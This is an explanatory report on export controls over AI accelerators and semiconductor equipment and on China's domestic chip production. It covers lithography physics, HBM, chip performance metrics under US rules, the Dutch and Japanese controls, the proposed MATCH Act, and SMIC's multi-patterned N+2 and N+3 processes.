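# Export Controls and China's Domestic Supply of AI Training Chips after 2025

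## What a training chip is made of and how its power is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators wired together. The leading designer of these chips is the American company Nvidia. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of advanced accelerators, the fast memory inside them, and the machines that make both. In response, China is building its own accelerators, led by the telecommunications company Huawei and its Ascend chips. How far those chips can replace imported ones depends on a long production chain, and China has relied on foreign firms at almost every stage of it.

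### Printing the circuits

Every chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine shines light through a plate called a mask to project the pattern of one circuit layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching machines then cut the pattern into the material underneath, deposition machines lay down new films, and inspection machines measure alignment and find defects. The factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

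China has depended on five companies for the advanced versions of these machines. ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography systems. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make etching and deposition tools, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. The companies also depend on sales to China. In 2024 China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), which summarises a congressional inquiry.

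The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print as k₁ × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect and focus, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. Engineers have already pushed k₁ close to its physical limit, so printing finer features requires a shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture.

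Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography gets its light from lasers filled with gases that do not normally combine, such as argon and fluorine. Given enough energy, their atoms briefly form pairs that give off ultraviolet light. ASML's *Light and lasers* lists a wavelength of 248 nanometres (nm) for krypton-fluorine lasers and 193 nm for the argon-fluorine lasers that advanced chips need. In a "dry" machine, the light travels from the last lens to the wafer through air, so the numerical aperture cannot reach 1.

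Immersion DUV keeps the 193 nm laser and puts a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains, and the machines can print features as small as 38 nm. The industry had planned to move to 157 nm light, but the new lenses split the beam, and engineers chose water partly because they could keep their existing masks and coatings, as Hofman (2023) recounts in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that ASML sold most of the immersion machines it shipped in 2024 to China. To print features finer than 38 nm, a factory has to build up one layer from several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, which China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, depends on.

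Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, and only ASML makes the machines. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Most materials absorb light of this wavelength, so the optics are extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. The aperture is smaller than in an immersion machine (0.33 on the standard model), but λ/NA still falls from 143 nm to 41 nm. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es point out in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that EUV needs far fewer steps for patterns that take 193 nm light several masks and many passes. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

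Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, with a figure such as "7 nm". The figure once gave the length of a transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. Around 2000 engineers began to raise density by other means, but the industry kept shrinking the number, so "7 nm" transistors have gates of 15 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. Labels also differ between companies, and WikiChip puts Intel's 10 nm on a level with other manufacturers' 7 nm. The distance from one gate to the next and the distance between neighbouring wires are better measures. Their product is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*. Because a node's name is a rough rank in transistor density, a factory can make "7 nm" chips on machines that print nothing finer than 38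 nm in one exposure.

### From die to package

A training chip does its arithmetic on the logic die. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a die can measure only about 850 square millimetres, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia designs its dies, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. China's designers also relied on TSMC. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found TSMC logic inside.

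A logic die needs a steady supply of numbers to multiply, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the logic die and joined to it by thousands of short parallel connections. The H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip against which others are usually compared, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) puts SK Hynix first. These companies make HBM on the same production lines as memory for PCs and servers (Jishnu and Ansari, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, 2026), so making more HBM leaves less capacity for the rest. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce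 HBM in volume.

Packaging joins the parts into one device by placing logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense wiring. The interposer's size limits how much the package can hold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way, on TSMC's packaging lines. China depends less on foreign suppliers for packaging than for other steps, because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Still, a manufacturer loses more from a single failed connection when the package holds more silicon.

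### From package to cluster

Accelerators communicate over two kinds of network. A fast scale-up network links a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, and a slower scale-out network links the groups. According to Epoch AI, each of the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack but only about 100 to chips outside it.

The effect of such a gap depends on the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, works through the case of a model spread over many chips that must pass data to one another at every layer. Each exchange moves about 6 megabytes per chip, which takes 121 microseconds over an InfiniBand link of 50 gigabytes a second and under 7 microseconds at 900 gigabytes a second. The slower link would limit DeepSeek's model to about 67 tokens (word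 fragments) a second and the faster one to about 1,200, both theoretical maximums. InfiniBand is also an Nvidia product, so a Chinese buyer who built a cluster this way got both its chips and its network from one American supplier.

A chip's supplier also provides the software layer through which programs use the hardware. This layer divides work among chips and times the movement of data so that the arithmetic units do not sit idle. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, which Epoch AI judges to be years behind. Good software raises utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves, and the effect can be large even on identical machines. Epoch AI cites a measurement by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which one program for serving a model produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228.

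### What training demands

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over trillions of tokens of text. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. A single H100 running at its full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second would take eight years to process one trillion tokens. Developers therefore split the text among many chips. They also split the model, because V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, more than eight times the memory of an H100.

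Training proceeds in steps. Each copy of the model is spread across a group of chips, which processes its own batch of text and computes a gradient, the direction in which every weight should change. The groups add up their gradients over the network, all copies apply the same update, and the next step begins. One slow chip or congested link therefore delays all the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds.

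A broken chip is worse, because in conventional training the whole job stops while engineers or their software swap in a replacement and every chip reloads the last saved state. *MoFa* (2025) gives weeks or months on tens of thousands of accelerators as the typical scale of large pretraining, and chips break often in runs of that size. With about 32,000 chips, Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training, and faulty HBM was the most common cause of interruption, at 23%. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at up to 10, which leaves as little as 8 minutes of useful training in every 18, or 44%. Their remedy restarts only the affected group while the rest carry on, which raises the figure to 80%. Chinese engineers have handled the problem well at moderate scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*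 (2025) reports 97% effective training time over a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

These figures matter for any attempt to make up for weak chips by using more of them. A developer whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many to do the same arithmetic in the same time. If each chip is as reliable as the faster one, failures happen twice as often. The chips also have more gradient data to exchange.

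Inference, the answering of queries, tolerates failures better than training because a modest group of chips can hold the whole model and serve its own users. If one group fails, the others are unaffected. But inference depends more on memory bandwidth. An H100 can perform almost 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it must use each weight many times per read to keep its arithmetic units busy. This happens in training and in prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, because both process many tokens at once. In decode, when the model writes its answer token by token, the chip must read the weights and the stored conversation again for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

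Training now also involves inference, because developers have models generate large numbers of answers and reinforce the good ones. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, calls inference central to training for this reason. A training cluster may therefore spend part of its time on inference, the work that memory limits most.

### Counting a chip's power

US rules measure an accelerator by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The formula is

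TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add computations in trillions per second. Each computation counts as two operations, so the first two factors together are the speed that a manufacturer prints on its data sheet.

Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in suitably prepared matrices. The rule uses the speed on dense matrices, without the shortcut, which is half as high, at 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,824. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so the TPP is practically the same. When the TPP differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest value.

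The strictest control applies to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, which is less than a third of the H100's. It also applies to smaller chips that do a lot of arithmetic for their size, if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's must be at least about 18, since no single die can be much larger than 850 square millimetres.

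Analysts usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips without a suitable 8-bit format, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. The ratio is usually close to the ratio of the two chips' TPPs, so a chip at the 4,800 threshold is worth about 0.3 H100e.

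Both measures count only theoretical arithmetic performance. The amount of training a cluster delivers is roughly the number of chips times peak speed, utilisation and hours of operation, and the H100e covers only the first two. Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing performance, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, so the two have the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China with much less arithmetic performance to stay under the limits, is 20% faster than the H100 at inference by IFP's figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly allows for this by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP. The H100e also leaves out networking and software, and omitting software probably overstates the total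 for Chinese chips, given the state of CANN. The H100e is still the best available unit for comparing national output, where the differences run to factors of ten or more, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar chips will train a model faster.

### What the rules restrict

The controls apply to three kinds of goods. The first is finished chips above the performance thresholds. This rule covers foundries as well as Nvidia. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted accelerator unless it can show otherwise by one of a few approved routes, so a Chinese designer cannot easily order its dies abroad. The second is HBM sold separately, which BIS defines by a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for chips. The third is the equipment that makes logic and memory,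 which is subject to a separate set of controls (Federal Register, 2023).

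## The restrictions on chip-making equipment

Governments can restrict exports of chip-making equipment by type of machine, intended use, or buyer. The United States does all three, and its foreign direct product rule extends its controls to machines built in other countries. The Netherlands and Japan mostly restrict types of machine. Exporters normally have to apply for a licence, which officials grant or refuse under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while "case by case" review can allow many exports.

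### How the American rules grew

The oldest restriction covers EUV machines. ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to SMIC, and in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, let the licence lapse. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that may not receive goods under US jurisdiction without a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Few machines fit that description, because a factory can use the same etcher for 28 nm and 7 nm chips, and SMIC kept buying equipment.

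On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The rule defined these as logic chips made at 16 or 14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors (which stand up from the wafer like fins), DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens, residents and companies also need a licence to support such a factory, even with equipment that has no American content. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory.

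A rule that restricts how equipment is used depends on what the exporter knows and on how the boundaries between factories are drawn. A company can legally buy a machine for a 28 nm line and later move it to a more advanced one. The toolmaker has broken no rule unless it knew of the plan.

The October 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, relied more on technical specifications, which officials can check before a machine ships. For immersion lithography, BIS used overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, where an error of 2 nm between exposures makes one gap 2 nm wider and the next 2 nm narrower. The new list covered immersion machines with an overlay of 2.4 nm or better and put those at 1.5 nm or better in a separate category.

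Most of those machines come from the Netherlands, so BIS also needed a legal basis to control their export. Normally a foreign-made machine bound for China falls under US export law only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. For machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, such as ASML's NXT:1980i, BIS cut that threshold to zero when the destination was a factory making advanced chips, so any controlled American part brought the machine under US law. The exporting country could exempt a machine from this rule by putting it on its own control list.

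On 2 December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making tools. That rule puts an item made abroad under US law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on them. BIS had used a version of it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The version for tools also covers any machine containing a chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, and nearly every chip factory uses American equipment, so this version covers almost any chip-making tool in the world.

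BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption. The exemption left the Dutch and Japanese governments to decide what their own companies could sell.

### What the Netherlands and Japan control

Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023, covering cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. The ordinance requires an individual licence for every destination outside a group of trusted countries. These destinations include China, though the ordinance does not name it. Japan added more equipment to the list in 2025.

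In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and for some deposition equipment. Until the end of that year, ASML could still deliver under licences it already held. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i, taking over the licensing of those models from the United States. It added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

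The rules for ASML's NXT:1980i show how the American and Dutch systems fit together. In 2022 ASML could ship one from the Netherlands to SMIC without any licence. From late 2023 it needed an American licence to ship one to an advanced factory, but no licence for an older one. Since September 2024 it has needed a Dutch licence for either. The Dutch government can refuse a licence but has no general policy of doing so, and some advanced tools still go to China legally.

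The table shows the restrictions on each type of tool as of December 2026. In addition to the restrictions listed, American rules limit purchases of any tool under US jurisdiction by factories making advanced chips and by companies on the Entity List.

| Tool | Main makers | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Barred |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | Licensed |
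| Dry DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Mostly free |
| Etch | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Licensed for listed types, otherwise free |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | Licensed for listed types, otherwise free |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) | Licensed for listed types, otherwise free |
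| Bonders, which join dies in a package or memory stack | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Mostly free |

### Servicing, spare parts and components

A ban on sales of new machines does not stop China from running the many it already owns. Those machines need constant maintenance, in which engineers recalibrate them, replace worn parts of the laser and optics, and install software that corrects for drift. A lithography machine that loses this support keeps running at first, but its overlay gets worse and it spends more time idle. Both problems affect factories that rely on multi-patterning early, because they send each wafer through the machine more often and have less room for error. A control on servicing could therefore reduce the output of machines that China bought years ago.

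American rules restrict servicing by limiting what US persons may do and by requiring licences for parts. The limits on US persons do not apply to a Dutch or Japanese engineer working for a Dutch or Japanese company. American toolmakers complain that this lets foreign competitors maintain production lines that they themselves have had to leave.

The United States can also restrict foreign machines through their components. The light sources in ASML's DUV machines come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. If the United States can forbid Cymer to supply light sources for machines bound for China, it does not have to claim authority over the finished Dutch machines. Chinese toolmakers also depend on imported components, and the October 2022 rule already required a licence for items that would help build controlled chip-making equipment in China.

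### What China bought in the meantime

Each rule came with months of warning or left some tools unrestricted, and Chinese buyers bought equipment while they could. According to ASML's annual reports, its sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, which raised China's share of its revenue from 14% to 36%. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, counted $28 billion of spending on chip-making equipment in China in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, though its figures include spending by foreign-owned factories there.

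The monthly customs data are stronger evidence than the annual figures that Chinese buyers stockpiled equipment ahead of the rules. In December 2023, the last month before the Dutch restrictions took full effect, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. The annual figures also reflect a long queue of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022, which ASML could fill only when customers elsewhere postponed theirs, and China's construction of many factories for older chips.

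China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. It was nearly a third in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts it at about one-fifth. Part of that decline may come from rising sales to customers outside China. Unlike a stock of memory chips, a lithography machine is not used up in production, so one delivered in 2023 keeps printing wafers as long as its owner can maintain it.

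### The affiliates rule and other changes since 2025

In 2025 BIS mainly tightened the rules on who could buy American chip-making equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory at factories in China, and BIS had given them standing permission to bring in American equipment. It withdrew that permission from the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences, starting with 2026. In September 2025 it also added two Chinese companies to the Entity List for acquiring American equipment for SMIC's subsidiaries.

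That case shows a weakness of the list, which restricts companies by name. If a listed company sets up a subsidiary, the subsidiary is a separate legal person, and an exporter may be free to sell to it until BIS adds its name. The affiliates rule of September 2025 closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. The rule adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30% of a factory and another owns 25%, exporters need the same licences to sell to the factory as to sell to its owners.

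The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the extension to the truce. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore still create a subsidiary that is not on any American list, but whether it can do so after January 2027 depends on trade negotiations.

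BIS's one other large rule in this period, issued on 19 November 2026, deals with remote access to AI chips and with the foundries that make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no new type of chip-making machine among the rule's changes. The main attempt to tighten the equipment controls has come from Congress.

### The MATCH Act

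Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the Senate. The bill, in full the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), aims to align what the allies control with what the United States controls.

As introduced, the bill would replace much of the system of overlay thresholds and factory-by-factory judgements with a ban on whole classes of equipment. Officials would have 60 days to list every tool that no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The list must include all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and the etching and deposition tools that make through-silicon vias, the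 vertical connections in stacked memory. A policy of denial would then apply to sales and servicing anywhere in China. The only exception is for existing factories that foreign companies own and operate, such as Samsung's.

A second set of provisions restricts sales to particular buyers. It applies to every item that is or can be made subject to US export rules, not just the listed tools, if the item is going to a "covered facility". The term includes any plant in China that makes advanced chips and any plant that SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC or the foundry Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. It also includes Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to foreign components, and all these companies' joint ventures and research partners, with no ownership threshold. For the companies it covers, the bill goes further than the suspended affiliates rule, and a president could not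 suspend it in a trade deal without Congress.

The bill defines servicing just as broadly. Servicing includes installation, repair, software updates, staff training and "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance", whether in person or remote. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who advised a SMIC technician by phone would need a licence, and the policy would be to refuse it.

The allies get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. US agencies may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If an ally misses the deadline, the agencies must impose the controls on its exports themselves. They can claim jurisdiction over the machines through the foreign direct product rule, restrict the use of American components in them, or both. An ally that later adopts the controls can have the American ones lifted. The act would expire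 after five years.

If the deadline is extended, Chinese buyers could have 240 days between the bill's enactment and the first American rule on an ally's machines. Customs figures for December 2023 suggest they would use that time to stockpile equipment. The bill's drafters recognised this problem and required officials who grant the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

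The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the amendments removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. The committee's substitute text would also let officials leave a named tool or company off the list if they explain their method to Congress and certify that the government has no contrary information (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

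In July lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, and it includes the MATCH Act. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called the new version softer than the original but said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The allies would still have 150 days, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the text.

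### The arguments over tighter allied rules

The case for the bill starts from the gaps between the national systems. If a Japanese company may sell or service a tool that an American company may not, the Chinese factory still gets its tool and the American company loses the sale. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports the bill because it would close such gaps and strengthen coordination with allies. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Baumgartner emphasises that the ban would cover immersion machines for both advanced and older chips. Because the same machine can make either, a nationwide ban would spare officials from having to establish which factory a machine will end up in.

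Results so far also favour controls that cover a whole country. The ban on EUV applies to all of China and has no exceptions for older factories. Epoch AI expects the ban and the slow progress of China's own machines to hold SMIC to the density of a 5 nm process until at least the end of the decade. The looser rules on immersion tools have worked less well, judging by ASML's sales. A ban on new immersion machines would barely affect the density SMIC can reach, since SMIC already owns machines capable of it. It would limit how much SMIC can expand production, and a ban on servicing would threaten its current production.

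The Dutch government objects mainly to the use of extraterritorial measures. Its foreign ministry called them "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports, because each country should set its own export rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the text in the week it came out. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) describes the trip as a final effort. The sponsors can answer that three years of consultation produced the gaps they want to close. But the Dutch extended their controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time without an American statute forcing them to, and can cite this in their defence.

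IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business. Even some American politicians who favour tighter controls have doubts about the bill's breadth. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad a few days before the negotiated text appeared.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but he is right about the mechanism. A Chinese factory that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic one, and a ban would give China's toolmakers the customers they lack. The argument is strongest for tools that Chinese companies can almost match, because a factory that lost the foreign version could soon switch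 to theirs. As introduced, the bill would force SMIC and the other companies it names to make that switch. Its nationwide ban targets equipment that China does not yet make in high volume at a comparable standard, but its restrictions on covered facilities have no such limit. For immersion lithography, the effect of a ban depends on whether Chinese machines arrive before the imported ones wear out. China has been funding the development of its own machines for years, with or without a ban.

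Even if the MATCH Act passes, its effect might depend on the Trump administration. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told members of the Dutch parliament that it was uncertain whether the administration would carry out the act, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). The administration has twice suspended the affiliates rule while negotiating with Beijing. Under the bill as introduced, American officials would also decide whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as U.S. controls.

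## SMIC: making 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips without EUV

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, including Huawei's phone processors and Ascend accelerators. It has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines. These can print lines and gaps no narrower than 38 nm, so their finest pitch (the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next) is 76 nm. SMIC's latest process, N+3, has pitches of about 32 nm.

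### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way to print finer lines is to split a layer's pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. The result is sensitive to overlay errors between the two exposures.

For the finest regular lines, chipmakers use self-aligned double patterning, in which a single exposure sets the position of every line:

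1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm, and an etching machine cuts them into a temporary material. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a film of even thickness, which covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. An etching machine that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the sides remains and forms thin walls called spacers.
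4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the wafer now has twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The factory uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.
6. Further exposures cut the lines to length. Cuts are necessary because the spacers run around the ends of each mandrel in closed loops, while a circuit needs lines that stop in particular places.

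Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first spacers as mandrels. A printed pitch of 128 nm becomes 64 nm and then 32 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer this sequence for N+3's transistor fins from a chip that SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut open. The table shows their measurements for several layers and the pitch the machine must print for each.

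| Layer in N+3 | Final pitch | Printed pitch | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | 128 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Second wiring layer (M1) | 38 nm | 76 nm | Double patterning |
| Third wiring layer (M2) | 40 nm | 80 nm | Double patterning |
| Middle wiring layers (M4 to M6) | 80–82 nm | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

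TSMC's N6, the closest comparable process, reaches almost the same density with its lowest wiring at about 40 nm, which needs only double patterning. TSMC also uses EUV for some of N6's layers.

Multi-patterning requires more exposures per wafer, so each lithography machine can process fewer wafers. As an illustration, an immersion machine running around the clock at 250 exposures an hour makes 180,000 exposures in a 30-day month. That is enough for 4,500 wafers if each needs 40 exposures, but only 3,000 if each needs 60. A factory that cannot freely buy more machines therefore gives up volume for density. Multi-patterning also adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection steps, which need their own machines and can each damage the wafer, and every additional mask costs money.

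The method also has its own sources of error, even though the spacers align themselves with the mandrels. With mandrels 20 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm and spacers 20 nm thick, removing the mandrels leaves gaps of 20 nm. These alternate with the gaps that already separated the spacers on neighbouring mandrels, which are also 20 nm wide (80 − 20 − 2 × 20). If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. A second round of spacers carries over this error and adds its own. In N+3's lowest wiring layer, line widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which STEEL Team and colleagues read as a sign of quadruple patterning.

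Cutting the lines reintroduces overlay errors. Each cut has to sever one line without touching its neighbours. If the lines and gaps are equally wide and the cut is as wide as the pitch, the cut can be misplaced by at most a quarter of the pitch. That margin is 20 nm at a pitch of 80 nm but only 8 nm at 32 nm, and errors in the size of the cut reduce it further. A single exposure also cannot print cuts that are too close together, so a dense layer may need several cut masks, each with its own overlay error.

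### What the teardowns found

SMIC publishes no roadmap for its advanced nodes. Most of what outsiders know comes from analysts who buy a product, slice up the chip and measure it under an electron microscope. The Canadian firm TechInsights found SMIC's first 7 nm-class process in a bitcoin-mining chip in 2022. A year later it identified the improved version, N+2, in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

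SMIC's next step was N+3, a scaled version of its 7 nm-class technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies it as the process used for the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights has since reconstructed the manufacturing sequence and full mask set in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. SMIC also uses N+3 to make the Ascend 950PR, one of Huawei's 2026 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

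The density of a logic process depends mainly on its gate pitch and the height of its standard cells, the blocks that designers arrange in rows to build logic. N+3 has the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6 and 5% shorter cells, so it is about 5% denser. N+2's gate pitch and cell height imply a density of about 93 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
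|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | About 93 (calculated) | In phones since 2023 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113 | In phones since 2025 |
| SMIC N+4 | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137 (projected) | Not yet seen in a product |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 108 | Several generations old |
| TSMC N3P | – | – | About 224 | Nvidia's Rubin generation |

SMIC also saved space through layout. Each N+3 transistor has two fins, where early designs had three or four, which makes the cell smaller but the transistor weaker. Unlike N6, N+3 places the electrical contact directly on top of the active part of the gate instead of beside it. Both N+3 and N6 separate neighbouring cells by one gate pitch instead of two.

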